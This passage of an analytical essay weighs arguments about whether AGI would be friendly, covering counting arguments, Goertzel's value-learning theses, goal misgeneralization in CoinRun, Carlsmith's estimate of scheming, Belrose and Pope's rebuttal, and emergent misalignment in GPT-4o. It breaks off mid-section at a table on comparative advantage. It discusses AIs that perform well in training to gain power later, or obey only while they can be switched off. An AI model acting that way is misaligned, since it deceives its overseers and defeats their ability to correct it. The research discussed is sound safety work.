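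A commenter on the 2026 essay gave what may be the best reply to the objection about measures. The commenter granted that there is no single correct way to weight possible minds, but argued that friendly minds get a tiny share under almost any weighting, unless a lot of very specific information is built into it. If you filled in the parameters of a neural network with a quadrillion layers at random, some of the results might be superintelligent, and a tiny fraction of those might be friendly. To make the friendly ones common, you would have to rig the random numbers in some elaborate way. On this view, the disagreement between measures doesn't matter much, because a friendly mind is hopelessly unlikely whether its share is 10⁻¹⁵ or 10⁻³⁰.

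The essay calls the claim that *almost all* measures give friendly minds a tiny share "a counting argument about counting arguments". The claim requires a way to weight the measures, so Bertrand's problem arises again, this time for measures instead of minds. A language with a built-in word for human values is one measure, and there are endlessly many others like it. Dismissing them as rigged relies on a judgment about which measures are reasonable, and counting can't provide that judgment.

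I think the author has the better logic, but the commenter has a valid point that doesn't depend on counting. In the example with 100 features, to raise the chance of success from 2⁻¹⁰⁰ to one half, a builder has to favour the right combination by a factor of 2⁹⁹, which takes 99 bits of information about which features are right. A process with no connection to what humans care about, or to anything correlated with it, could supply that information only by an extraordinary fluke. So if an AGI's goals come from such a process, we should expect them to be bad. This is close to what Yudkowsky meant by the burden of improbability, and I don't see a good answer to it. But it has little bearing on Goertzel's project, because the teaching he planned would have supplied some of that information, though perhaps not enough.

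Nobody has to put the information in on purpose, either. The essay gives the example of legs. It supposes that, of all the possible strings of DNA that would produce an animal at least as intelligent as a mouse, hardly any would produce one with legs, and most would produce blobs of brain. If you reasoned only from the count, you would be astonished to meet an intelligent animal that could walk. Yet evolution readily produces legs without anyone rigging it to do so, because animals living on land had to move to reach their food.

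Nobody has counted those genomes, so the blobs of brain are a guess. The more serious problem with the comparison is that legs help the animal that has them. For friendliness to arise as easily, the way people make AGIs would have to reward it as reliably as evolution rewards walking. Maybe it does, but the example of legs doesn't show that. The author claimed only that we don't know how hard it is to set up such a process, which seems right.

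Gyges's comparison with creationism has the same limit. Gyges pointed out that the proteins we use to see red and green are about 96% alike, so evolution didn't need to find one from scratch when it already had the other. Creationists who count all the possible proteins overlook this. But we know that evolution found working proteins because we are alive and can see, whereas nobody has yet seen how a superintelligence turns out. The creationists' mistake shows that a counting argument can fail badly, but it doesn't show whether an AGI would be friendly.

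The same caution applies to comforting arguments. Minds that want to torture people are presumably a minuscule part of mind design space, but another Less Wrong commenter pointed out that this has almost nothing to do with the odds of getting one. Somebody might build one deliberately, or by making a small mistake while aiming for a friendly mind.

Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope have argued that counting arguments provide no evidence of doom. The essay's author thought they provide some evidence, but less the further they get from how people actually train AI systems. The commenter who discussed an enormous neural network disagreed with much of the essay but reached a similar conclusion. They put the chance that a random superintelligent network is friendly at 1 in 10⁹⁹⁹⁹, then raised it to about 20% for a network trained on ordinary data, and to perhaps 50% after further training to make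 it behave. They stressed that these were the first numbers that came to mind. An estimate that rises that far depends almost entirely on beliefs about training.

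## Are the AGIs that people build anything like random draws?

Goertzel thinks the AGIs people build obviously won't be random draws. In his 2025 essay, he accepted that a mind chosen at random probably wouldn't care about humans, but wrote that choosing one that way would be a "very bizarre and difficult thing to do". He expects people to make "mind children" that start with some version of human values and the purpose of serving at least some humans, and so come from a "very biased distribution".

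He didn't make this objection in his original 2010 post, where his only doubt about the premise was whether great intelligence tends to bring empathy with it. The later objection, which he was making by 2012, is better because it would still apply if nearly every possible mind were hostile.

Gyges gives some reasons to think the bias is strong. The closest thing to a random draw in modern AI is a large untrained neural network, which produces noise or nothing. To make it useful, people train it on enormous amounts of data, most of which humans produced. New systems also usually resemble earlier ones. Gyges thinks it would be hard to make an intelligent AI without giving it a lot of information about human values, since you'd have to leave out all of language for a start. An AI trained purely on mathematics might be an exception.

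But an AI can have information about human values without sharing them, just as a con artist can know what people want without caring about them. Goertzel's description of the distribution assumes that builders will succeed in giving an AGI some version of human values, which is much of what his opponents doubt. Without that assumption, he is only saying that builders will try to make something good. How much this helps depends on how often such attempts fail, and on what the builders make when they do.

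### Bugs and beehives

In 2010, some of Goertzel's critics in the *Ben Goertzel* thread had already answered him without appealing to random minds. They compared AGI to untested software, since programmers don't write programs at random but still produce bugs. Someone added that an AGI with a bug in its goals wouldn't want to fix it.

This exchange began with a dispute over the phrase "the default case", which Yudkowsky had used for the bad outcome. One commenter complained that the phrase was unclear, and suspected that its vagueness protected it from critics. Another reader suggested that the default case is whatever will most probably happen unless someone takes specific steps to avoid it. For example, if you knock down a beehive, you get stung by default, but you can avoid this by putting on a beekeeper's suit first.

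This definition of "default" is reasonable, but it makes the claim much weaker. As the first commenter noticed, it also implies that a software company's new application will crash or loop forever by default. Software companies know this and take steps to prevent it, so nobody expects their next operating system upgrade to wreck their computer. Similarly, "disaster is the default" would describe builders who take no precautions, but the Scary Idea was also supposed to apply to Goertzel, who was planning to take some.

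One commenter made a good reply, roughly that nobody had invented the beekeeper's suit yet. Humanity had no way to check whether an AI was friendly, so anyone who launched an AGI would do so without quality control. This would make the analogy with commercial software too comforting, especially if a test run could itself start a takeoff. Another commenter observed that a lot of software fails to do what its customers need even when it has no bugs. People tend to underestimate how common this is because they mostly use programs that turned out well.

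The boldest claim in the thread was that the target is so small that "anything but a proof" leaves roughly a 0% chance of a good outcome. The bug analogy doesn't support this, since companies rarely prove their programs correct and most of the programs people rely on work tolerably well anyway. The size of the target doesn't support it either. In the earlier example with 100 features, a builder who got each feature right 99% of the time, with independent mistakes, succeeded more than a third of the time. To justify a figure near 0%, the commenter would have had to show that any amount of skill short of a proof is practically worthless, and they didn't try to.

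Another commenter in the thread saw a "large, continuous spectrum" between hoping for the best and waiting for a formal proof. They wanted researchers to move towards proof, but thought that a proof about anything so complicated would be as likely to contain bugs as the program itself. If so, a proof wouldn't guarantee a good outcome.

The bug analogy gives us a reason to expect mistakes from careful people. In 2010, though, it lacked an example of the dangerous kind of mistake, one that leaves a system highly competent but changes its goal. Researchers later produced a very small example in a video game.

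### The agent that ignored the coin

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained an AI agent to play CoinRun, a game in which a character starts on the left of each level and must get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. They used reinforcement learning, a method that strengthens whatever behaviour leads to a reward. The agent got 10 points for reaching the coin and nothing for anything else. In the training levels, the coin was always at the far right, next to a wall. They then tested the agent on levels where the coin could be anywhere.

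The agent was still good at avoiding obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the right end of the level. During training, "get the coin" and "go right" had earned the same reward, and going right was apparently easier to learn. To find out whether the agent was heading for the wall, the researchers made the wall passable. The agent reached it 114 times and ran through it every time. They called this kind of failure goal misgeneralization, in which an agent keeps its abilities in a new situation but pursues the wrong goal.

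This failure can be hard to see in a score. *CoinRun* (2023) describes a similar experiment, in which researchers trained an agent on 100,000 levels and tested it on 50,000 new ones with the coin in random places. The agent got the coin in 59.13% of them, but an agent that ignores the coin will often bump into it on the way to the right. The score was only 3.63 percentage points above the baseline, and the paper suggests that the agent may have gained even those points just by being good at not dying or getting stuck.

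Langosco and colleagues found similar failures in other games:

- **Cheese in a maze.** They trained an agent to find cheese that was always in the top right corner. When they put the cheese somewhere else, the agent went to the corner.
- **Lines and gems.** They trained an agent to reach a yellow line, then gave it a choice between a red line and a yellow gem. It went for the gem 89% of the time.
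- **Keys and chests.** They rewarded an agent for opening chests, in mazes with twice as many chests as keys. When they reversed the numbers, the agent went out of its way to collect all the keys, though half of them were useless to it.

None of these agents was anything like a random draw, since an agent with a random goal wouldn't have finished the levels. Their goals were so close to the intended ones that nobody could have seen the difference in the training levels. So Goertzel is right that training produces a heavily biased selection of minds, but as his critics point out, that selection can still include minds with the wrong goals. With the coin, the researchers rewarded exactly what they wanted, and their mistake was in the choice of levels.

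The problem was surprisingly easy to fix. When the researchers put the coin in a random place in just 2% of the training levels, the agent became much better at pursuing it, and more random levels helped further. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the experiment with the coins spread over the rightmost 20% of each training level, and that was enough for the agent to find coins anywhere.

The agent mostly learned to get the coin, which is a problem for anyone who reasons by counting possible goals. An enormous number of strange goals would also fit those mixed training levels, such as going for the coin only when it is in one of the places where it appeared in training, so someone going by the count would expect the agent to learn one of those.

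The fix doesn't always work so well, though. In the maze, the researchers let the cheese appear in a larger and larger region around the corner, and the agent kept using location as a guide until the region was quite large. The researchers also knew exactly what had gone wrong, whereas the builders of an AGI would have to anticipate everything that occurs together in training but might occur separately later.

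One of those things is human control. Suppose one AGI wants to do what people ask, and another wants to do it only as long as people can switch it off. They might behave identically throughout training. To do the equivalent of moving the coin, builders would have to let the AGI take over the world in 2% of the training cases. They could fake those cases, but a clever enough AGI might recognise the fakes.

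### Counting the schemers

Carlsmith (2023), in *Scheming AIs*, considered an AI of the second sort. He was working at Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, and wanted to know how likely it was that an AI would perform well in training as part of a strategy for gaining power later. He called such an AI a schemer. One of the main arguments for expecting schemers was a new version of the counting argument, which goes like this:

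1. An AI that isn't a schemer needs fairly specific goals to get a high reward in training.
2. A schemer can have almost any long-term goal, such as making paperclips or finding huge prime numbers, because getting a high reward now helps it to pursue that goal later.
3. So there are more possible schemers that get a high reward than non-schemers that do.
4. So, other things equal, we should expect training to produce a schemer.

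Goertzel's objection doesn't apply to this argument, which covers only AIs that do well in training and so already allows for builders selecting for good behaviour. Builders might get the behaviour they select for and still have an AI with alien goals.

But the argument does treat each kind of AI that does well as equally likely, which made Carlsmith uneasy. He compared it to arguing that nobody will ever build a working car because almost no arrangement of car parts is one. He wrote that if there are 2¹⁰⁰ schemer-like goals for every other goal, and each small training step can halve the number of remaining goals, then 100 steps are enough to overcome those odds. A very large training run may have more than a million steps.

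The steps only help if something in training favours the non-schemer. If the two kinds of AI behave identically and do equally well, even a million steps won't separate them. Carlsmith hoped that schemers would do worse, because they have to spend effort on their long-term plans and on looking for a chance to act. Builders might be able to make any such handicap larger, for example by giving the AI less time to think.

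He put more trust in what he called the hazy counting argument. On this argument, there seem to be lots of ways for an AI to end up as a schemer, so we should take the possibility seriously unless we have a strong reason to think training will avoid them. He admitted that this was "unprincipled and informal". Overall, he estimated a 25% chance of scheming in a somewhat better-than-human AI that had goals, understood its situation and was trained with the usual methods of the time.

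### The same argument about arithmetic

Belrose and Pope (2024) replied with a parody in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*. A neural network can fit the examples it learns from perfectly while giving nonsense answers to everything else, which is called overfitting. A network has to compute a fairly specific function to do well on new problems, but an overfitted network can do almost anything outside its examples. By the parody's reasoning, more possible networks overfit than do well on new problems, so, other things equal, we should expect training to produce one that overfits.

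Their example was a network that learned to add four-digit numbers. There are 100 million possible pairs of numbers and 19,999 possible sums, and the network saw only 992 problems. The number of functions that get all 992 right is

19,999^(100,000,000 − 992)

which has more than 430 million digits. The share of them that also get at least half of the other problems right is so small that standard high-precision software rounds it to zero. Yet networks trained on these examples do learn to add numbers they haven't seen.

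Neural networks can represent the bad functions. Belrose and Pope cited work by Tom Goldstein and colleagues, who deliberately trained networks to get the training examples right and fail on new ones. These networks did no better than chance on new examples, and many had internal settings similar to those of a good network. Ordinary training nevertheless led to a network that got 98.5% of new examples right. Bigger networks also usually do better than smaller ones, although the count suggests they should do worse because they can represent more bad functions.

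Belrose and Pope concluded that the chance of scheming emerging spontaneously was perhaps 0.1% or less, which is 250 times lower than Carlsmith's estimate.

The parody refutes the strict version of the counting argument by showing that "most of the networks that fit the training data have this property" doesn't imply "training will probably produce a network with this property". It's less clear what the parody shows about schemers, and Carlsmith defended the hazy version in his reply. If all you know about Bob is that he ate out on Saturday in a city with a thousand Chinese restaurants, a hundred Mexican ones and one Indian one, it seems reasonable to think there's a good chance he ate Chinese food. Suppose you then learn that he also had a choice between a thousand cinemas and a hundred golf courses, and he played golf. Counting would have misled you about his afternoon, but you still don't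 know much about his taste in food.

It might have been reasonable to worry about overfitting before anyone had checked. Networks turned out not to overfit as badly as the counting argument suggests, but that is good news about scheming only if whatever prevents overfitting also prevents scheming. A commenter on the 2026 essay *counting arguments in ai safety* made a similar point, and the essay's author agreed. The commenter said that a growing, blurry mole should be examined by a doctor instead of guessed about, but that until then it is still more worrying than an ordinary one.

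Whatever prevents overfitting may not prevent scheming. A common explanation for why networks generalise is that training favours simple functions, partly because more settings of a network produce them. Addition is much simpler than a function that gives correct sums on 992 problems and nonsense on the rest. But the simplest goal isn't always the intended one, as the agent that ran past the coin showed. A schemer also isn't complicated in the way an overfitted network is, since it can pursue one simple goal everywhere.

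A commenter on Belrose and Pope's essay, writing after GPT-5's release in 2025, argued that test results can't settle this. If an AI is clever enough to scheme, then *every* goal is compatible with its training, because the best way to serve any goal is to give the right answers for now. High scores on new problems show that a network hasn't overfitted, but a schemer would get high scores too. The commenter thought that the CoinRun agents were nowhere near capable of scheming, and doubted that scheming was a good way to think about current language models. They agreed that if scheming were ruled out for other reasons, counting arguments would provide negligible evidence of doom.

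Belrose and Pope had other reasons to doubt that AIs would scheme. One was that neural networks tend to learn functions whose outputs change little when their inputs change little, while a schemer has to change its behaviour dramatically when it notices a subtle sign that it could escape. They also thought that a goal is just a convenient description of how an AI behaves, rather than a separate component inside it.

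They illustrated this with the philosopher Jerry Fodor's puzzle about whether a frog that snaps at flies is aiming at flies or at little black dots. In a pond where nearly all the black dots are flies, evolution can't favour one aim over the other. Belrose and Pope answered that evolution only has to produce frogs that behave the right way in the situations they are likely to meet, and that training only has to do the same for AIs.

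That works for frogs because ponds don't change much. The coin agent also behaved correctly in every situation it was likely to meet, until somebody moved the coin. A powerful AGI would presumably change the world a great deal, and then have to act in situations nobody had trained it for. Belrose and Pope removed one reason to expect schemers, but didn't give strong enough reasons to rule schemers out, so 0.1% looks far too confident. Carlsmith's 25% is also a guess, though he presented it as one.

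### What training does to language models

Neither side had much evidence in 2024 about what training does to the values of an AI that can discuss values. There is more now, mostly from language models, which companies train on human writing and then train further to act as helpful assistants. Goertzel doesn't think that making these models bigger will produce AGI, and he says that his own system, Hyperon, works very differently. But he cites them as a hint that teaching values to an AI is feasible, because people can influence their behaviour through training.

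*Emergent Misalignment* (Betley et al., 2025) showed that this influence can go badly wrong. The researchers trained GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that already behaved well as an assistant, on 6,000 examples in which an assistant answers requests for code with insecure code and doesn't mention the flaws. They then asked it a selected set of open-ended questions about other things. About 20% of the time it gave malicious or otherwise alarming answers, including that AIs should enslave humans. The original model gave no such answers. When the researchers changed the training examples so that the user asked for insecure code for a computer security class, the effect went away, although the code was the same.

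This counts against the hope that an AGI that starts near human values will stay there. Nobody had trained the model to be hostile to humans, yet a small amount of training on one narrow task changed how it talked about many other subjects. But its bad answers sounded like a villain from a science fiction film, which is a very human idea of an evil AI, rather than like a random mind. Goertzel's biased distribution apparently includes minds that resemble the villains in human stories as well as the heroes.

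Good behaviour can also carry over to situations that nobody trained for. Another commenter on Belrose and Pope's essay pointed out that language model assistants follow instructions they never saw in training. They can even do this in other languages, although the examples that taught them to follow instructions were in English. This is some evidence for Goertzel's side, but an assistant can follow instructions well without caring about the people who give them.

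Researchers at Anthropic, which develops the Claude language models, don't seem to think they have solved the problem of giving an AI good values. In a December 2026 account of the priorities of the company's interpretability team, which studies what happens inside its models, Jack Lindsey wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This judgment comes from people who presumably want their company's training to work. If character training usually has such narrow effects, an AGI could start near human values in the conversations its makers check and much further from them elsewhere. Asking the AGI about its values wouldn't necessarily reveal the gap, since it could know the right answers without acting on them.

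## Would almost human values be good enough?

Suppose training mostly works, and an AGI ends up with nearly all of human values. Yudkowsky argued in *Value is Fragile* (2009) that the future it made could still be close to worthless. He imagined a mind with almost every human value except boredom, our desire not to keep doing the same thing. This mind finds the best possible experience and replays it until the end of time. If the experience was joyful and loving the first time, it is just as joyful and loving the billionth time, so the mind's other values give it no reason to stop.

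Yudkowsky also imagined a mind that values the feelings people enjoy most without caring whether they correspond to anything real, so that it feels as if it is helping a friend when there is no friend. Another mind might not value conscious experience, and might make real discoveries with nobody there to enjoy them, though he admitted he didn't know whether this was possible. His *In Praise of Boredom* says that losing any one of sympathy, boredom or consciousness would mean losing most of the future's expected value.

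Yudkowsky thought that more than one kind of mistake would be fatal, but not that every mistake would be. So knowing that an AGI's values are "almost human" doesn't tell you much until you know which part is missing. He didn't estimate what share of the possible mistakes are fatal, and he wrote that a full defence of his claim would draw on 75% of his posts on the blog Overcoming Bias. His claim was also about whether the future would be worth having, which isn't the same as whether humans would survive.

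Yudkowsky rejected the objection that any intelligent agent would have boredom because it is useful. He replied that an agent needs to explore only until it has found something good enough, and can then stick with that. With a billion years to fill, it might spend a million of them searching and the other 999 million repeating the best option it found. Humans want some novelty even when they don't expect to find anything better. An AGI that kept running into new engineering problems would presumably keep exploring solutions to them, but that wouldn't make it want variety in anybody's experiences.

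### Wrong from the start, or wrong later

Goertzel summarized the fragility premise as the claim that an AGI with roughly human values was likely to "rapidly diverge" from them. One commenter in the *Ben Goertzel* thread thought the main difficulty was getting the values into an AGI at all, and said most AGI programmers seemed to underestimate this difficulty and go for "hacky" solutions.

If the builders misspecify the values, the AGI is wrong from the start and may pursue the wrong values faithfully forever, whereas an AGI whose values drift starts out fine and changes later, perhaps through thousands of small rewrites of its own code. Yudkowsky's mind without boredom is a case of misspecification, since it never changes its values.

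The distinction between mistakes in an AGI's original goals and later drift in those goals matters because fixing one problem can make the other worse. If an AGI never lets anyone alter its goals, they won't drift, but any mistake its makers left in them is permanent. If people can easily correct its goals, they can fix a mistake, but they or the AGI can also introduce new ones.

### Does human history show that value is robust?

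Goertzel thought human value was robust because it has changed over a long history and varies today, and he expected it to keep changing alongside AGI and other technology.

This is a reasonable reply to someone who thinks any change in values is a disaster, but Yudkowsky looked forward to a galaxy full of strange beings with goals he couldn't understand, provided that human values had guided the changes. Goertzel, like Hanson, was less worried about where changing values might lead.

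History is a poor test of how far values can safely drift. Everyone whose values changed had a human brain, so much stayed the same. The Romans disagreed with us about slavery, for example, but they felt boredom as we do. We also judge the changes by the values we ended up with. Goertzel himself made a similar point in a 2015 essay for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies. He thought people had probably lost many values that cavemen considered essential, and that if we believe we kept the essential ones, it is because *we* decide which ones were essential.

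His argument is even weaker against the worry about misspecification. It helps a little, because builders have a bigger target if many different human value systems would lead to a good future. But a mind without boredom is outside that target, no matter how many human cultures the target includes. The traits all cultures share are also the ones builders are most likely to leave out, because they have never met anyone without them.

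Goertzel had a better reply to that worry. He agreed with Yudkowsky that human value is complex, but added that it is also fuzzy and always shifting. Because people mostly grasp it through experience and empathy, he thought the best way to give an AGI human values is probably to interact with it in real life. The commenter who had complained about hacky solutions thought the fuzziness was a reason for extra care, and found it odd that Goertzel almost presented it as a point against Yudkowsky. The fuzziness is a good reason not to write the values down as a list, but it also makes it harder to check whether the AGI has learned them.

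Another commenter denied that anyone had shown the core of Friendliness to be complex, and compared it to the Mandelbrot set, an endlessly intricate shape that comes from a simple formula. Perhaps ethics has a simple formula too, but builders would still have to find it, and giving an AGI the wrong formula could be just as bad as giving it an incomplete list.

### What happens to whatever the goal leaves out

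A small made-up example shows how much can depend on one omission. Suppose a mind has 100 units of resources. It spends *x* of them on making experiences good and *y* on making them varied, and people value the result like this:

value = √x + √y

Because of the square roots, each extra unit adds less than the one before, so the best split is 50 and 50, which gives a value of about 14.1. Suppose the mind's goal leaves out variety and is just √x. A weak optimizer might move only a few units away from variety, but a strong one moves all of them, because every unit given to variety could have raised *x* instead. Variety then falls to zero and the value falls to 10, a loss of 29%.

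That is a bad result, but it isn't a worthless future. Suppose instead that quality and variety multiply:

value = √x × √y

The best split now gives 50, and leaving out variety gives zero. So Yudkowsky's conclusion depends on some human values working more like multiplication than addition. Boredom is a persuasive example because endless repetition seems to spoil everything else. But if you think a billion copies of a wonderful moment are still worth a good deal, the loss is closer to the loss in the first version.

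"Almost human" could also mean that every value is present but some are weighted slightly wrong. If the mind's goal is √x + 0.9√y, it spends about 55 units on quality and 45 on variety, and the loss is less than 1% whether the true values add or multiply. But the goal also needs roughly the right shape, because a mind that maximizes x + 0.9y, with no square roots, again spends everything on quality.

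Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell proved a more general result in *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2021). In their model, people care about several attributes of the world, and limited resources force trade-offs between them. A robot is given a fixed goal that includes only some of these attributes, and it pursues that goal as far as it can.

They illustrate this with a system that recommends content to users. Its designers care about the sum of advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. The squares of the four amounts can add up to at most 100. Revenue is easy to measure, engagement quality and content diversity are harder, and community well-being is hardest. The designers tell the system to maximize only revenue and engagement quality.

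Suppose that revenue and engagement start at 1 each, and diversity and well-being at 7 each, for a total of 16. As the system increases revenue and engagement, the two things in its goal, the total rises to 20, when all four are at 5, and then falls. When the system finishes, revenue and engagement are at about 7.07 each, diversity and well-being are at zero, and the total is about 14.1, lower than at the start. Anyone who checked only the early results would have thought the goal was good. Goertzel plans to learn from early AGIs, and their results could be misleading in the same way.

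The omitted attributes hit their minimum for a simple reason. If one were still above it, the robot could lower it slightly and use the freed resources to raise something in its goal, so it wouldn't have finished. As Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell point out, this alone doesn't guarantee a bad outcome. They proved that the outcome gets worse than any level you care to name under two conditions:

- **Extremes are bad or impossible.** If you push the world far enough in any direction, you reach a state that either can't exist or that people wouldn't want. This holds, for example, if costs and benefits simply add up across attributes, each attribute always costs at least some minimum amount to raise, and its benefit relative to its cost keeps shrinking towards zero.
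- **An omitted attribute can fall far enough.** In the example with √x + √y, variety can't go below zero, which is why the loss stops at 29%.

The theorem also assumes that nobody changes the goal. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell showed that people can do better if they regularly replace it with one covering whatever matters most to them at the time, relative to the resources it takes. Each step is then guaranteed to improve things, as long as some attributes still matter more than others. But this works only if the robot doesn't waste resources, change the world too quickly for people to keep up, or stop them from updating its goal. If it might waste resources, the safest policy is to switch it off immediately.

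They also considered a robot that keeps every omitted attribute unchanged. Progress on its goal is then real progress, but the robot has to protect things that nobody has listed for it.

This is fairly good support for Goertzel's plan to build AGIs gradually and correct them along the way, because an incomplete goal needn't be a disaster while people can still change it. But it doesn't help if the first serious mistake leaves people unable to make further corrections.

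Other work treats incomplete goals as more or less unavoidable. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018) compares AI designers with people who write contracts, since both must turn what they want into rules for someone else's behaviour. *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (2026) assumes that no goal can be specified completely and correctly, and extends the problem to AIs that answer to many people. A goal that covers everything you care about might leave out something your neighbour cares about. The variety of human values therefore looks like a difficulty as well as a sign of robustness.

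Goertzel might reply that the model describes the wrong kind of mind. In *Superintelligence*, a review of Nick Bostrom's book on the subject, Goertzel (2015) complained that Bostrom and Yudkowsky mistook the dangers of AIs that maximize a reward for dangers of AI in general. He preferred to see intelligence as open-ended self-organization. The theorem wouldn't apply to an AGI that stopped well short of maximizing anything. But Goertzel's own design, OpenCog, was designed to spend much of its effort looking for actions likely to achieve its top-level goals, so he couldn't set the problem aside completely.

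### Teaching values instead of writing them down

Goertzel later turned his hopes for teaching into two claims, which he called the Value Learning Thesis and the Value Evolution Thesis in *Infusing Advanced AGIs with Human-Like Value Systems* (2016). He thought they were more solid than Bostrom's arguments for fearing AGI, though "far from definitively proven". He had already stated them in full in the IEET essay.

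According to the Value Learning Thesis, if people teach an AGI some variety of human values as it grows from below human intelligence to the human level, it will very probably come to hold those values. The thesis assumes that the teaching is consistent and thorough and happens through real interactions, and that the AGI has little computing power to spare beyond what it needs to do as people ask. Goertzel reasoned that human values are so complicated that they are easier to have than to fake, much as telling the truth is easier than maintaining a web of lies.

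This argument is about deception, but a mind can lack a value without deceiving anybody. The agent that ran past the coin, for example, wasn't pretending to like coins. Faking human values may also take less computing power than Goertzel thought, because an AGI that serves people well already needs a detailed understanding of what they want. The condition about computing power might not hold for long, since a successful AGI would probably get more of it.

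It would count against the thesis if an AGI fit Goertzel's description and behaved well in its lessons, but then acted on different values elsewhere. Goertzel hoped to test the idea in a lab, and accepted that it might hold for only some designs. The agents and language models in the experiments described earlier weren't human-level AGIs raised in this way, so their failures are a warning but don't refute the thesis. A test would also need some way to tell whether an AGI's values were human. In *Defining Human Values for Value Learners*, Kaj Sotala argued that no satisfactory definition of human values existed and proposed one based on how the brain represents value.

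The Value Evolution Thesis covers what happens when an AGI with human values improves itself carefully, studying each change beforehand and undoing the obviously bad ones. Goertzel expected the range of minds it might become to closely resemble the range that humans with the same values would produce by carefully upgrading themselves. The thesis applies only if both the AGI and the humans believe that a mind's important features don't depend much on what it is made of.

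He didn't expect today's values to survive this. He thought the resulting minds might seem bizarre or outrageous to us, but that our upgraded descendants would too. So he accepted that values would drift, and asked only that the values of AGIs drift in the way ours would. That standard may be fair, but it wouldn't reassure anyone who would hate both futures.

Goertzel named two things that could defeat the thesis. What a mind is made of might matter after all, so that humans and AGIs would change themselves in different ways, or tiny initial differences might grow into enormous ones. He replied to the second that humans would scatter as well, so the range of human outcomes could still match the range of AGI outcomes. That is possible, but two groups can both scatter widely and still end up in different places.

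The assumption of careful self-improvement is also doubtful. A commenter in the *Ben Goertzel* thread pointed out that if several AGIs are improving themselves at once, the least cautious one wins. In Goertzel's human example, a person's close peers can undo a bad change, but he left the AGI to set up its own safeguards. An AGI that started without boredom would check every change by the standards of a mind without boredom, and would have no reason to add it.

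Goertzel came close to describing this failure in *Getting Human-Like Values into Advanced OpenCog AGIs* (2015). He listed novelty among the top-level goals he might give an OpenCog system. But an exact measure of novelty might take too much computation, so the system would rely on rough approximations. If these were bad, he wrote, it might mistakenly believe it was experiencing novelty, and also conclude that improving its estimates would bring none. He thought the same could happen with a goal like helping people to be pleased and fulfilled. He hoped that living and working with humans would keep the approximations close enough.

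Even if all went well, Goertzel expected OpenCog's values to be human only in a fairly loose sense. The system would be more consistent than people are, and less inclined to favour those similar to itself. It wouldn't care more about a starving child in front of it than about one on the other side of the world. Some people would call that an improvement, and others would say it had lost something essential about love. Goertzel acknowledged that the values he predicted were essentially his own, and that people who prefer older ways of life would be less happy with them.

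## Why would an AGI that is indifferent to people kill them?

Most AGIs with bad goals would be indifferent to people rather than hostile. But most things that are indifferent to us never kill us, so indifference alone doesn't explain why an AGI would. Goertzel's reconstruction offers only a brief remark that such a mind might want our molecules for something else. A skeptic could reply that a very intelligent mind would come to care about others, that living people would be worth more to it than their molecules, or that it would need neither.

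### Does intelligence bring kindness?

In the 2010 post, Goertzel was tentative about his "connectedness with the universe" idea because he thought nobody yet fully understood how intelligence and empathy were related.

Goertzel expressed a similar intuition more sharply in 2012 (Muehlhauser and Goertzel 2012). He defined intelligence as achieving complex goals in complex environments, so a machine that reshaped every molecule in the universe into an image of Mickey Mouse would count as extremely intelligent. But he felt that this was a stupid goal, somehow "out of harmony with the Cosmos". Muehlhauser replied that he didn't know what the remark about the Cosmos meant, and that the goal was stupid only by the standards of Goertzel's own goals. An agent that wants images of Mickey Mouse acts intelligently by making them.

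Muehlhauser relied on the orthogonality thesis, the claim that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal. Bostrom used this name in a 2012 paper. In *Instrumental Divergence* (2024), the philosopher Dmitri Gallow illustrated the thesis with a superintelligence that wants nothing more than to dance the Macarena or to reshape the Earth into a tetrahedron.

A commenter on *Goertzel on Friendly AI* supported the thesis with a simple argument that you can sketch a design that stores the goal in one place and solves problems in another, as a pocket calculator does, and then improve the problem-solving part as much as you like without changing the goal. Another commenter had argued that an AI would notice that a goal like making paperclips was arbitrary and could be changed. The reply was that the AI might well notice this but would need a reason to change its goal, and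 its reasons come from the goal it already has.

By 2025 Goertzel accepted that an arbitrarily intelligent mind could in theory have an arbitrarily stupid value system, but he denied that this happens much in practice. He wrote that mammals are more intelligent than reptiles or earthworms and also tend to have more compassion and warmth. Humans care about a wider range of creatures than most other mammals do, which he put down to our greater intelligence.

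The orthogonality thesis doesn't refute this. Any adult height can go with any shoe size, but tall people still tend to have big feet. Similarly, all combinations of intelligence and kindness might be possible without being equally likely. The thesis is a good answer to the claim that a superintelligence is bound to be kind, but it doesn't give the probability that one will be.

Goertzel still needs the pattern to carry over from animals to machines, which depends on why animals have it. Mammals feed and protect their young, and many live in groups, so warmth is useful to them for reasons that have little to do with intelligence. In 2010, a commenter in the *Ben Goertzel* thread was willing to believe that a social animal needs empathy almost as much as eyesight, but saw no reason why it would feel any for beings its ancestors never dealt with, or why an engineered mind would have empathy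 at all. Even among animals, intelligence doesn't always come with warmth. Octopuses are clever, but they mostly live alone and sometimes eat each other, and humans, the cleverest mammals, slaughter other animals on an industrial scale.

Goertzel also thought language models showed that intelligence and values aren't orthogonal, but they look more like evidence that the two are. If further training can make the same model nicer or nastier, as it did when GPT-4o was trained on insecure code, the model's intelligence evidently hadn't determined its values.

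One commenter in the 2010 thread went further than Goertzel and claimed that, beyond a certain point, intelligence requires empathy because the consequences of lacking it are too severe. Someone offered human psychopaths as a counterexample, since they seem to do all right although other people try to detect and stop them. Another reader replied that nobody tries to eliminate the psychopaths who understand that cooperating is in their own interest, and that the rest typically do very badly. Someone else noted that the psychopaths we know about are the ones who were bad at hiding it. The first commenter answered that no psychopath was intelligent enough, or lived long enough, to test the claim. That may be true, but it would mean that no human can test the claim, and the commenter had no other evidence.

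A psychopath who cooperates out of self-interest is a useful model of an indifferent AGI. Such a person can be a good neighbour as long as cooperating benefits them.

### Would it rather trade?

A commenter in the thread thought it would go on paying, because "a sufficiently clever AI should understand Comparative Advantage". This is the economic principle that two parties can both gain from trade even if one of them is better at everything. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that an AGI and a person can each spend an hour on one of two jobs:

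| | Chips designed in an hour | Copper mined in an hour |
|---|---|---|
| AGI | 100 | 50 kg |
| Person | 1 | 10 kg |

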